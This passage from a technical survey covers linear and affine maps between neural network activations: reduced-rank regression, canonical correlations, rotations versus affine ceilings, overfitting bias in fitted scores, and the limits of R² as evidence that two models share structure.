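because the unrestricted errors Y − Ŷ are uncorrelated with everything computed linearly from X. Only the second term depends on M, so the task is to approximate the unrestricted predictions in k dimensions. Principal component analysis of Ŷ does this. If the columns of V_k are the top k principal directions of the predictions, the solution is

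M = WᵀV_kV_kᵀ

These directions are eigenvectors of Σyx Σxx⁻¹ Σxy, computed here from the sample. The trace of this matrix is the numerator of the linear ceiling. The score at rank k is the sum of the matrix's k largest eigenvalues divided by tr(Σyy). Computing the score for each k shows how many dimensions the linear relation needs. Izenman gave this solution in 1975, and Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven prove that it is equivalent to two others that look quite different.

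Wu and Pillow show that keeping only the k largest singular values of a fitted W can discard directions that contribute more to the predictions, because the singular values don't account for how much the source varies along each direction. Suppose W multiplies one source direction by 2 and another by 1, and the source has variance 1 along the first and 9 along the second. The first contributes 2² × 1 = 4 units of variance to the predictions, and the second contributes 1² × 9 = 9. At rank one, truncating W keeps the first direction, while reduced-rank regression keeps the second.

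The two restrictions can be combined by replacing W with the ridge solution in the reduced-rank procedure. Wu and Pillow tested this on recordings from a primate's visual cortex, predicting 37 neurons in area V2 from 111 in area V1. Without a penalty, the score on held-out data peaked at rank 4. With ridge, it was higher at every rank and kept improving up to rank 7. They picked the penalty with the lowest test error, which favours ridge slightly. Still, the number of dimensions that two systems appear to share can depend on the fitting method.

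Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a well-chosen penalty improves predictions on new inputs but makes a score harder to interpret as a measure of similarity.

### Rescaling the source or the target

If we replace the source X with XM, where M is any invertible matrix, the least-squares solution changes from Wᵀ to M⁻¹Wᵀ, and the predictions stay the same because XMM⁻¹Wᵀ = XWᵀ. The unpenalised affine score therefore does not depend on how large each source direction is or on the angles between directions. Ridge predictions can change under M because the penalty depends on the size of each direction, but they stay the same when M is a rotation.

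Transforming the target, however, can change the score. Replacing Y with YM changes the errors from E to EM, and the ratio ‖EM‖²/‖YM‖² generally differs from ‖E‖²/‖Y‖². Only rotating the target or scaling all of it by one common factor is sure to leave the score unchanged.

Canonical correlations make this dependence explicit. The first, ρ₁, is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of source units and any weighted sum of target units. The second is the highest correlation available from sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the narrower space runs out of directions. They are the singular values of

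Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2)

and stay the same under any invertible transformation of either space. Kornblith and colleagues show that the affine score is a weighted average of their squares:

R² = a₁ρ₁² + a₂ρ₂² + …

The weight aᵢ is the share of the target's variance that the i-th target sum accounts for. If the target has more dimensions than the source, the leftover target directions count as having zero correlation.

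Rescaling the target's axes can change R² without changing the canonical correlations. For example, when the correlations are 0.9 and 0.3 and the target's two axes are the matching directions, with equal variance on both, R² is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. Multiplying the first axis by ten raises R² to 0.80, and multiplying the second axis instead lowers it to 0.10.

This can change the conclusions drawn from real networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers for translation from different initializations. They then tried to match each of one model's twelve sublayers to the corresponding sublayer in another model by picking the most similar one. In the residual stream, this worked 37% of the time with the affine R² and 95% of the time with the average squared canonical correlation, which is the affine R² for a whitened target. The two scores differ only in how they weight the target's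 directions.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat spaces related by any invertible matrix as equivalent, partly because they disagree about whether scale matters. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) treats such spaces as equivalent and uses canonical correlations. Kornblith and colleagues prefer to keep scale, because gradient descent learns along the largest directions of its input first and networks trained from different starting points have similar large principal components. A score that ignores scale in both networks cannot distinguish a pair that matches only in its large components from a pair that matches only in its small ones. The affine R² may satisfy neither side, because it ignores scale in the source but depends on it in the target.

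Wu and Pillow point out that reduced-rank regression on a whitened target finds the canonical directions. *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions* (2024) uses this link to estimate those directions from an ordinary regression.

### The gap between the affine map and a rotation

For whitened spaces of equal width, we can compare the families of maps exactly. Each canonical direction of the source then has variance 1, as does its partner in the target, and their correlation is ρᵢ. The best rotation turns each source direction onto its partner, and so does the affine map. They differ only in the factor w by which they multiply the source along that direction. The expected squared error is 1 − 2wρᵢ + w², so the score for the direction is

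2wρᵢ − w²

The affine map can have a different w for each direction. The score for direction i is highest at w = ρᵢ, where it equals ρᵢ², so the overall score is the mean of the ρᵢ². A rotation with one scale factor has the same w in every direction. Its score is highest when w is the mean of the ρᵢ, where it equals the square of that mean. A plain rotation has w = 1 and scores twice the mean of the ρᵢ, minus 1, as in the previous section.

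| Canonical correlations | Affine map | Rotation with one scale factor | Rotation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance. The affine map's advantage over a scaled rotation is therefore

mean of ρᵢ² − (mean of ρᵢ)² = variance of the ρᵢ

When the ρᵢ are 0.9 and 0.3, this difference is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. The plain rotation loses a further (1 − mean of ρᵢ)², here 0.16, because it cannot shrink its predictions.

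The gap can be small even when the two models are only weakly related. If both correlations are 0.6, the gap is zero, but neither map predicts more than 36% of the variance. The gap is largest, at 0.25, when half of the directions correspond perfectly and the other half are unrelated. The affine map then keeps the matching directions and discards the rest, while the rotation has to keep them all.

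On whitened data, the gap measures only how unevenly the correspondence is spread over directions, but on raw activations it also reflects differences in scale. For example, the two features with swapped sizes in the previous section have canonical correlations of 1, but the affine map scores 1 while the best rotation scores −0.60. If a large gap on raw activations mostly disappears after whitening, differences in scale probably caused it, though whitening also gives more weight to small target directions.

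### When prediction works in only one direction

Suppose a source has 100 uncorrelated dimensions, each with variance 1, and the target consists of the first two. An affine map from source to target can copy those two coordinates and ignore the other 98, for an R² of 1. In the opposite direction, the two known coordinates are uncorrelated with the other 98, so the best affine map predicts the mean for those, and R² is 2/100 = 0.02.

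Both canonical correlations are 1, whichever space is the source. The usual summary averages their squares over the width of the narrower space, so it equals 1 despite the 98 missing dimensions. R² doesn't directly measure containment either, because it depends on variance. If the two shared dimensions held 90% of the larger space's variance, the reverse R² would be 0.90 instead of 0.02, even though 98 dimensions would still be missing.

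Scores can also depend on which model is being predicted when neither space contains the other. Suppose the canonical correlations are again 0.9 and 0.3, and the first model has ten times as much spread along the first canonical direction as along the second, while the second model has the reverse. Predicting the first model from the second gives an R² of 0.80, while predicting the second from the first gives 0.10. Both models have two dimensions and the canonical correlations are the same both ways, so the difference arises only because the models have most of their variance along different directions.

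Predicting the source from the target requires a new fit, because the inverse of W is generally not the best map back. For two single units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 0.5 in each direction. Inverting the forward map would give a weight of 2 and an R² of −2. A rotation fitted between spaces of equal width needs no second fit, because its transpose is the best rotation back.

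### Ordering encoders by what they map onto

If one model maps onto another but not the reverse, it is natural to place the first above the second. Chan and colleagues (2024), in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, turn this idea into a formal ordering. A language encoder is a function that turns any text into a vector. For encoders h and g, they define

d(h, g) = the smallest achievable value of the largest error |h(t) − ψ(g(t))|

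where the largest error is over all possible texts t, and the choice is over all invertible affine maps ψ. This is the cost of turning g into h. It differs from R² in that a single badly predicted text can determine it.

We apply ψ only to g. If we could transform both encoders' outputs, we could shrink both sets of vectors towards a single point, and the distance between any two encoders with bounded outputs would be zero. Rotations and shifts preserve the distances between vectors, so if we restrict ψ to them, the distance between two encoders is the same whichever one we transform.

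When d(h, g) = 0, an affine map can bring g arbitrarily close to h, and g ranks at or above h. Composing two affine maps gives another affine map, so if g maps onto h and h maps onto a third encoder, g also maps onto the third. Some pairs are unordered because neither encoder maps onto the other.

The main theorem connects this ordering to rank, the number of dimensions over which an encoder's vectors spread. If d(h, g) = 0, the rank of h is at most the rank of g, because an affine map cannot spread vectors over more dimensions than they already occupy. If the ranks are also equal, a single invertible affine map turns g into h exactly, and its inverse turns h back into g. Therefore, if prediction with zero error is possible in only one direction, the source has the higher rank.

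Chan and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much linear classifiers can differ. A linear classifier on h multiplies h's vectors by a matrix A, adds a constant, and converts the results to probabilities. Applying the same classifier to ψ(g(t)) gives a classifier on g whose probabilities differ by at most c‖A‖d(h, g) on any text, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector and c depends on the conversion to probabilities. They state another bound for all linear classifiers at once, but it is informative only when the match is exact. It uses the largest distance over all affine transformations of h, and scaling h up increases the distance without limit unless it is zero. Any bound covering all linear classifiers has this limitation, because a classifier with large enough weights can magnify any small difference.

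They experimented with ELECTRA, RoBERTa and 25 MultiBERTs, which are copies of the language encoder BERT trained from different random seeds. They fitted an affine map between every pair of encoders on texts from standard language tasks, then recorded the largest error on the same texts. Some encoders were consistently easier to map onto than others, almost regardless of which encoder the map started from. In early layers, these were the same encoders for every task.

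Rank may explain part of this pattern. On three of the six datasets, encoders with lower numerical rank were easier to map onto, with rank correlations of 0.31, 0.39 and 0.61. But when Chan and colleagues artificially reduced the rank of the MultiBERTs, the distances were mostly symmetric. Scale is another possible explanation, because they did not divide the error by the target's spread. An encoder with tightly clustered vectors would therefore look easy to map onto even if the map captured little of its variation.

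They also tested whether close encoders support similar classifiers, using the last layer of the MultiBERTs. On a movie-review task, the difference in a trained classifier's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the affine distance and 0.94 with the Procrustes distance. The rank correlations were only 0.08 and 0.10, so a few extreme pairs of models probably produced most of the relationship. The affine distance was a better predictor of the largest difference over 100 classifiers trained on random labels, with rank correlations of 0.62 on the movie reviews and 0.35 on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

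## What each map bounds

No linear translator from one model's activations to another's has a lower expected squared error than the best affine map over the whole data distribution. Researchers often treat an affine map's score as an upper bound on any translation between the two, but this can fail if the translator is nonlinear, the map was fitted on a finite sample, or success is measured in another way.

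### Which translators each map limits

For a family of maps F, let R²(F) be the highest score that any member reaches over the whole data distribution. If F is part of a larger family G, the best map in F is also available in G, so

R²(F) ≤ R²(G)

When G contains all affine maps, R²(G) is the linear ceiling. No method that predicts the target by multiplying the source by a matrix and adding a constant can achieve a higher R², however it obtains the matrix. This applies both to matrices trained on the target model's own task and to matrices that pair up units.

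The best rotation limits far fewer methods. Reordering units, with or without flipping their signs, is a rotation or reflection, so no one-to-one matching of units can score higher than the best rotation unless it also rescales them. In the earlier example of two features with swapped sizes, the units already match one to one, and giving each its own weight scores 1, while the best rotation scores −0.60.

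| Translator (equal widths) | Limited by the best rotation? | Limited by the linear ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units, with or without sign changes | Yes | Yes |
| Reordering with a separate weight for each unit | No | Yes |
| Matrix with few non-zero weights | No | Yes |
| Matrix of low rank | No | Yes |
| Whitening, rotating, then restoring the target's covariance | No | Yes |
| Nonlinear network | No | No |

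Researchers usually match units by correlation, which ignores scale. Scaling every unit to variance 1 first restores the best rotation's score as an upper bound on the matching's score. A matching with average correlation r then scores 2r − 1, and the best rotation scores 2S/(nd) − 1, where S is again the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The average correlation of any one-to-one matching is therefore at most S/(nd).

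The best rotation is an affine map, so its score is a lower bound on the linear ceiling. A low score does not rule out a high ceiling, as the swapped features show.

The levels can be far apart in trained models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four language models of one to two billion parameters from different developers. They paired each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the best-correlated coordinate of another and found a median absolute correlation of 0.14, at which a coordinate predicts about 2% of its partner's variance. Affine maps between the same models predicted 61% of the target's variance on average.

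### The ceiling and its estimates

Researchers can't compute the ceiling exactly because they have only a sample of pairs, not the whole data distribution. The scores from that sample fall on predictable sides of the ceiling.

Let L(f) be the mean squared error of a map f over the whole distribution. Let f* be the map in the family with the smallest error, and let L* be that error. The researcher fits f̂, the map in the family with the smallest mean squared error on the training pairs, so its training error is at most that of f*. Since f* doesn't depend on the sample, its training error averages to L* over repeated samples. The training error of f̂, averaged over repeated samples, is therefore at most L*.

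Over the whole distribution the order reverses, because no map in the family has a smaller error than f*. Held-out pairs played no part in choosing f̂, so the average error on them is an unbiased estimate of L(f̂), which is at least L*. Together,

expected training error ≤ L* ≤ expected held-out error

The argument applies to rotations, affine maps and neural networks, provided that the fit finds the smallest training error. Ridge regression doesn't, because it minimises the training error plus a penalty on the weights. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the training error rises towards the target's variance, which may be far above L*. The right-hand inequality still holds, since the ridge solution is an affine map.

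On average, the training R² is above the ceiling and the held-out R² is below it. A high held-out R² is therefore good evidence of a high ceiling, while a low one may only be due to having too few activation pairs. With a small held-out sample, the score can still exceed the ceiling by chance, and reporting only the best of many layer pairs biases the result upward.

### How large the gap can be

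The gap is easy to calculate when the data are unrelated. Suppose the source has p dimensions, the target is independent of it, and both are Gaussian with mean zero. The best affine map always predicts zero, so the linear ceiling is 0.

Take one target unit with variance σ². Its n training values form a vector in n dimensions, and least squares projects this vector onto the p-dimensional space that the source columns span. A random vector has on average p/n of its squared length in such a space, so

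expected training R² = p/n

For a new input x, the error has two parts. One is the new target value itself, with variance σ², which nothing in the source predicts. The other is the prediction, which should be zero but isn't. Given X, the fitted weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the prediction has variance σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Since least-squares predictions don't depend on the source's scaling, we can give x the identity as its covariance. Averaging over x then gives σ² tr((XᵀX)⁻¹), and for Gaussian data the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is the identity divided by n − p − 1. The two parts are independent and add up to σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)). Hence

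expected held-out R² = −p/(n − p − 1)

Here "expected R²" means one minus the ratio of the expected error to the target's variance. This value is the same for every target unit, so it is also the pooled score for a target of any width.

With p = 2048 and n = 4000, the training R² is 2048/4000 = 0.51, and a researcher who looked only at this score would conclude that two unrelated models share half their variance. The held-out R² is −2048/1951 = −1.05, which means that on new inputs the map has about twice the squared error of always guessing the mean.

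If the two models are related and jointly Gaussian with linear ceiling C, only the unpredictable share 1 − C causes trouble, and the formulas become

expected training R² = 1 − (1 − C)(n − p)/n

expected held-out R² = 1 − (1 − C)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

The table shows both scores for a source of 2,048 dimensions.

| Training pairs | Ceiling 0: training | Ceiling 0: held-out | Ceiling 0.8: training | Ceiling 0.8: held-out |
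|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0.98 | −40.2 | 0.995 | −7.23 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | −1.05 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Overfitting is worst when the number of samples is only slightly larger than the source's width, because the map then has just enough freedom to fit nearly all the noise. A ridge penalty reduces overfitting considerably, so researchers rarely fit the map without one.

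Sampling error can even reverse the order of the families. Suppose the unrelated source and target both have 2,048 dimensions and the same total variance. Any rotation then has an expected held-out R² of −1, because its output is as large as the target and unrelated to it. With 4,000 pairs, the fitted rotation scores slightly higher than the fitted affine map (−1 against −1.05), although the ceiling is −1 for rotations and 0 for affine maps. When a rotation beats an affine map in squared error on held-out data, the cause is too few pairs or a badly chosen penalty, because the best affine map over the whole distribution is never worse than the best rotation.

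### One pair of layers, one distribution of inputs

A ceiling applies only to the two layers and the inputs used to measure it. A different source layer may predict the target better, and concatenating several source layers cannot lower the ceiling, since the map can give the extra coordinates zero weight. The choice of layer also matters for rotations. In the twelve-layer models of *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, the rotation identified translations best in layers 6 to 8, not at the output.

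The ceiling for the same two networks can range from 0 to 1 depending on the inputs. Suppose a source unit has the value x and a target unit has the value |x|. The two are identical if x is always positive, so the ceiling is 1, but they are uncorrelated if x is symmetric around zero, so the ceiling is 0.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much this matters, using Procrustes and linear prediction at the second-to-last layer. Both scores fell when the inputs were scrambled sentences or lists of words, but they fell less than the score from representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two models' distances between inputs. When the inputs came from a single class, defined by meaning, entities mentioned or task, the models aligned at least as well as on the full sample. A ceiling measured on ordinary text could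 therefore be too high for unusual inputs and too low for a narrow topic.

### Can a nonlinear map do better?

The |x| example also shows what a nonlinear map can gain, since taking the absolute value predicts the target perfectly where every affine map fails. Whether nonlinear maps predict much better than affine ones between trained models has to be tested, and Ognev and colleagues appear to provide direct evidence.

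They trained one sparse autoencoder for all four models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same 32,768 coefficients, of which only 128 are active at any point in the text. To translate from one model to another, they use the source's encoder and the target's decoder. This map is nonlinear because the encoder selects which coefficients are active.

According to the main text, this shared code beats the strongest affine map for all twelve ordered pairs of models, and an appendix gives the figures. A ridge regression with a tuned penalty, fitted on 1.7 million positions, reached an average R² of 0.610 on held-out text. A version of the shared code trained for eight passes over the data reached 0.726, and its lead ranged from 0.085 to 0.179 across the model pairs. A shortage of training positions cannot explain this lead. With 1.7 million positions and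 at most 2,048 dimensions, the formula above puts the affine map's expected shortfall at about 0.0005. Neighbouring positions in a text are not independent, so the true shortfall is probably larger, but hardly by the factor of about two hundred needed to account for the average lead.

However, the comparison is not like for like, because the shared code's prediction uses information from the target activation it is meant to predict, and the affine map's does not. Before decoding, Ognev and colleagues rescale the source's coefficients by the ratio of the two models' code lengths, which requires the target's activation at the same position. They also scale all four models' codes to equal length, sum them, and let every model use only the coefficients at the sum's 128 largest entries, so the target influences which coefficients are available.

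The size of this help is only partly known. In an earlier, smaller set-up, replacing the target's code length with a fixed learned scale lowered the average score from 0.602 to 0.545. That drop is smaller than the lead over the affine map, but it comes from a different training run, and the choice of coefficients still depended partly on the target. Ognev and colleagues also tested translation with coefficients chosen from the source alone and a fixed scale for each pair. They measured how well the target model predicted text with the translated activations, which on average avoided 94% of the damage caused by replacing the target's activations with their mean. They give no affine figure for this test, so it is unknown whether a nonlinear translator that uses only the source would beat the linear ceiling between these models.

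The same appendix includes a fitted map that scores below the best map in its own family. Ognev and colleagues compared two kinds of map for predicting one model's coefficients from another's. Multiplying each coefficient by its own constant reached an R² between 0.69 and 0.74. The more flexible maps, which included a dense ridge regression from all coefficients to all coefficients, reached only 0.66 to 0.70 and scored lower on all six pairs. Multiplying each coefficient by a constant is one of the linear maps the dense regression could have produced, so the best dense map must score at least as well, and the fitted one fell short of that best map.

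### Squared error and retrieval

The ceiling also depends on the loss, but the best unpenalised affine map is the same however the squared error weights the target directions. Its least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the source, so it gives the best linear prediction of each direction separately. A rotation has to trade off accuracy in some directions against accuracy in others, so the best rotation changes with the weights.

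Retrieval accuracy is not a weighted squared error, and it can rank two maps in the opposite order from R². For example, the targets could be (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), with each prediction matched to the target that has the highest cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length. A map that predicts the first coordinate exactly and always predicts zero for the second has a squared error of 1 per input out of a variance of 101, so its R² is 0.99. But each of its predictions is equally similar to two targets, so the match is correct only half the time. A map that predicts every target at twice its length has an R² of 0, but its matches are always correct.

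The disagreement between squared error and retrieval accuracy in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, noted earlier, held for all 36 language pairs. At the final layer, the affine map had the lower squared error, and the rotation had the higher retrieval accuracy when the candidates included the training sentences. The study used about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair, with one 768-dimensional vector per sentence, and fitted the maps on four fifths of the sentences.

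| | Mean squared error | Retrieval among test sentences | Retrieval among all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% | 77.5% |
| Affine map (ridge) | 0.439 | 81.4% | 66.3% |
| Small nonlinear network | 0.456 | 80.9% | 64.3% |

The study's explanation, distorted angles, is a hypothesis, and sampling error could be another cause. With 4,000 training pairs and 768 source dimensions, an unpenalised affine map would have a held-out error 24% above the minimum if the data were Gaussian. The tuned penalty should reduce this excess but not eliminate it, and the extra noise could easily move a prediction closer to the wrong sentence. The nonlinear network, which also has far more freedom than a rotation, did worst at retrieval. Refitting all three maps on many more sentences would help distinguish the two explanations.

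The study then measured the rotation's error at layer 8 for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The Frobenius norm of the error matrix was 0.79 to 0.93 times that of the target matrix. R² is at most one minus the square of this ratio, so it was at most 0.38 for the best pair and 0.14 for the worst. Yet at this layer the rotation found the right French sentence among a few thousand candidates 98% of the time, so retrieval at this scale evidently works even when prediction is far from accurate.

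The error was also spread over many directions. Its effective dimension was 147 to 246 out of 768, compared with 43 to 67 for the targets. Between 88% and 93% of the squared error lay outside the target's ten largest directions, and 68% to 73% outside the largest fifty. The study concludes that the rotation is accurate where the target has most of its variance, and that a more flexible map could correct little of the remaining error.

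These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. If the error were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, 99% of it would fall outside any ten directions and 93% outside any fifty. The actual error is therefore more concentrated in the target's main directions than an even spread would be. It may still be small there relative to the target's variance, since the squared error in the ten largest directions is at most about a tenth of the target's total squared length. An affine map can still reduce scattered error, because it can shrink hundreds of unmatched source directions at once, which a rotation cannot. At the final layer, the affine map removed more than a third of the rotation's squared error. A better argument that the remaining error does little harm is that rotated activations can carry facts from one model to another.

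In steering, too, a rotation could score higher than the best linear map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* sets the best linear map's steering result at 100%, but ridge regression fits that map by minimising squared error, not the loss of steering strength. In Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, the rotation did as well as a calibrated ridge map.

### Using the ceiling as a yardstick

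A ceiling helps us judge a more restricted map, because the ratio of their scores separates the loss due to the restriction from the limits of the source. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) uses a ceiling this way within single models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and at each layer a small router picks a few of them for every token. The researchers wanted to know whether the information the routers read changes from layer to layer in the same way throughout the model.

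At each layer they keep only the directions of the residual stream that can affect the router's choice, between 15 and 63 depending on the model. They rotate all the layers into common coordinates with a version of Procrustes that aligns many sets of points at once. Then they fit a single affine map, shared across all depths, that predicts each layer's state from the previous layer's. They compare it with a separate affine map for each pair of neighbouring layers. The separate maps could all be set equal to the shared one, so their best possible fit is at least as good.

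| Model | No change assumed | One shared map | Separate maps | Shared ÷ separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.378 | 0.544 | 0.620 | 0.88 |
| OLMoE | 0.284 | 0.486 | 0.553 | 0.88 |
| Phi-tiny | 0.613 | 0.707 | 0.788 | 0.90 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 0.138 | 0.385 | 0.486 | 0.79 |

The first column gives the scores for predicting that the next layer's state equals the current one. In Phi-tiny, this prediction reaches 78% of the yardstick, so a ratio of 0.90 is due in large part to states that barely change after alignment. The shared map closes between 54% and 75% of the gap between this baseline and the yardstick.

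The alignment matters for the shared map. Without it, the map's R² in Granite is 0.071, and with random rotations it is 0.081. Separate unpenalised affine maps would score the same whether the activations were aligned, unaligned or randomly rotated. Labzin and colleagues emphasise that the shared map is much smaller, with 992 parameters in Granite against about 22,800 for the separate maps. But this count leaves out the rotations, which have 465 free parameters each in 31 dimensions and add about 11,000 across Granite's 24 layers. With them included, the shared description is roughly half the size of the separate maps, rather than one twenty-third.

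Labzin and colleagues also show that a map can have a high R² without preserving the information the router uses to choose experts. They repeated the prediction with the same number of the residual stream's largest principal components. In Granite, these components were much easier to predict from layer to layer than the router's directions, with an R² of 0.855 against 0.542 in that test. Yet a decoder recovered only 80% of the router's chosen experts from the principal components, compared with 99.9% from the router's directions.

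### A ladder of maps for prompt effects

Nested families of maps can also break a change in activations into parts. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compare a model's activations under two prompts, for example one asking about the topic of a set of stories and the other about the emotion in the same stories. The source and target are the hidden states at the last input token under the first and second prompts, respectively. They fit five families of increasing freedom: a constant shift, a rotation with one scale factor, a rotation with a separate factor for each axis, an affine map, and a small neural network. Each family's contribution is the rise in held-out score over the family before it.

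Across three language models, three vision-language models and six datasets, the constant shift contributed most, followed by the affine step and then the rotation. Separate axis factors and the neural network added little. This ranking depends on an unusual baseline, because Cheng and Kriegeskorte divide the error by the squared difference between the untransformed source and the target, not by the target's squared deviation from its mean. Suppose the prompt moves the mean by a squared distance of 9, the target's squared deviation from its mean is 1, and the squared error between the centred source and the centred target is 1. A constant shift then reduces the error from 10 to 1 and scores 0.9. By the usual R², the shifted source scores 0, no better than guessing the target's mean. A large contribution from the shift therefore shows that the prompt moves all the activations together, but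 not how well the map predicts differences between stimuli.

The later steps depend heavily on sample size. Each dataset has between 1,000 and 1,920 stimuli, and each round uses four fifths of them for fitting, while the models' hidden states have at least 2,560 dimensions. An affine map has enough parameters to fit that many pairs almost perfectly, and the only regularisation is a fixed ridge penalty of 1, so its held-out score is probably well below its ceiling. Each contribution is the difference between two understated scores, so it can be too high or too low. Cheng and Kriegeskorte note that it can be negative when the larger family generalises worse.

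They also call the neural network's contribution a lower bound on what nonlinear maps could add. The network can't represent some affine maps, because it passes everything through 512 hidden units. Its output can vary in at most 512 dimensions, whereas an affine map can use all the dimensions of the activations. The network's small contribution is therefore weak evidence that the effect of a prompt is nearly linear.

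Cheng and Kriegeskorte then put the mapped states back into the model at a single layer and generated answers. The constant shift moved many answers towards the second prompt's task, and each further family of maps improved them. The affine map was the first to come close to restoring the pattern of distances between stimuli that the second prompt produces. The constant shift explained most of the squared error, but it could not help restore this pattern because it leaves all those distances unchanged.

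## Why good linear prediction does not show shared structure

When an affine map predicts one model's activations from another's on held-out inputs, it is tempting to conclude that the two models share features. Shared structure means that both models represent the same features in a corresponding way, and a high R² implies this only with several further premises:

1. The map predicts most of the target's features, not just its largest directions.
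2. The match comes from what the models learned, not only from the input they both received.
3. The directions that the map matches are the ones the models use as features.
4. A source that predicts the target also corresponds to it.
5. The score reflects how well the two spaces agree on average.

Any of these can be false even if a researcher measures the held-out score correctly.

### A few directions can hold most of the variance

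Suppose the target has 100 uncorrelated directions, and one of them accounts for 90% of the variance. A map that predicts this direction perfectly and the other 99 not at all has an R² of 0.90. If we whiten the target first, every direction counts equally and the R² is 0.01.

This matters because the small directions sometimes contain more than noise. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. One of their scores was the R² of a ridge regression that predicted the recordings from the synthetic data, cross-validated across experimental conditions. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. With some ridge penalties, R² came close to 1, but a classifier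 decoded the task variables less well from the synthetic data than from the recordings.

This is probably because the synthetic data matched the recordings' largest principal components first. Smaller components, including some that carried task information, appeared only at very high scores. Cloos and colleagues built these data to score well, so the experiment shows that data can reach a high R² while missing some task information, but it doesn't show whether trained models usually do this.

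Similarity scores differ in how much they favour large directions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products between inputs in one model with those in the other:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Suppose the target has two directions, with variances 90 and 10. The source copies the first exactly but has unrelated noise of variance 10 in place of the second. CKA is 90²/(90² + 10²) = 0.99, because it squares the variances. The affine map scores 0.90, and the best rotation scores only 0.80 because a rotation cannot remove the noise. Cloos and colleagues found a similar ordering on one set of recordings. A Procrustes score of 0.9 (a rescaled angle) guaranteed an unpenalised regression score above 0.9, but a regression score of 0.9 was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

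One can argue that a high score is meaningful because the high-variance directions, which tend to be similar in separately trained networks, are the ones that matter. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers at a 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. For such a layer, a score dominated by those ten directions captures the information needed to compute the output. The argument is weaker for the residual stream of a language model, where a few huge coordinates can hold much of the variance.

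Whitening keeps high-variance directions from dominating the measured fit. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented two-dimensional representation that should encode two concepts but lacks one. A model that adds up the effects of both concepts explains 99.1% of the raw variance, but only 56.4% after whitening. But whitening also gives full weight to directions that contain only noise.

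### Both models receive the same input

Suppose two language models each look up the current token in their own table of random vectors and do nothing else. Neither has learned anything about language. If a text uses 500 different tokens and the source model's vectors have 2,000 dimensions, the 500 source vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so some matrix maps each one exactly to the target model's vector for the same token. A map fitted on part of the text then has an R² of 1 on the rest, because the same 500 tokens occur in both parts.

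Holding out whole tokens exposes the problem, because the map cannot predict a random vector for a token that was not in its training data. Holding out positions in the text does not. If both models keep a separate vector for each place in the sequence, a linear map can also predict one model's position vectors from the other's, even if the two models represent meaning differently.

Real vocabularies have more tokens than a typical source has dimensions, so an exact fit for every token is usually impossible. But a small number of tokens make up a large share of ordinary text, and the residual stream starts as the token's embedding, so token identity could still account for much of the score.

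More general measures of dependence have the same problem. Kornblith and colleagues consider mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, whatever the layers compute. Two models that both preserve all the information in their input would likewise have the maximum possible mutual information.

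Untrained networks offer one test of whether shared input explains the agreement between models, because they receive the same input as trained ones. Shang and colleagues fitted rotations between whitened activations and compared displacements, the vectors from one input's activation to another's. Displacements in pairs of trained language models had an average cosine of 0.73 on image captions, while the cosine for randomly initialised networks was close to zero. A shared input is therefore not enough to produce this agreement under a rotation. It could still explain part of an affine map's score between trained models, because they may encode token identity more prominently than untrained ones. A more direct check is to predict the target's activations from token and position alone, then measure how much adding the source's activations improves the prediction.

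### Different features can span the same space

Even perfect linear prediction does not show which directions a model treats as features. Suppose the source holds two features, f and g, in separate units, while the target holds f + g and f − g. An affine map predicts either model's activations perfectly from the other's, and so does an orthogonal map with a single scale factor. But if each model's next layer sets negative values to zero, the two layers compute different functions of f and g. With f = 3 and g = −2, the source passes on 3 and 0, while the target passes on 1 and 5.

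An affine map can also predict well between representations whose geometries differ greatly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, for some pairs of representations, ridge regression reaches an R² of 1 while CKA tends to zero. The earlier example of two features with swapped sizes comes close to this. The features have variances of 100 and 1 in the source and 1 and 100 in the target, so the affine map scores 1, but CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. Conversely, a CKA near 1 guarantees a high ridge score.

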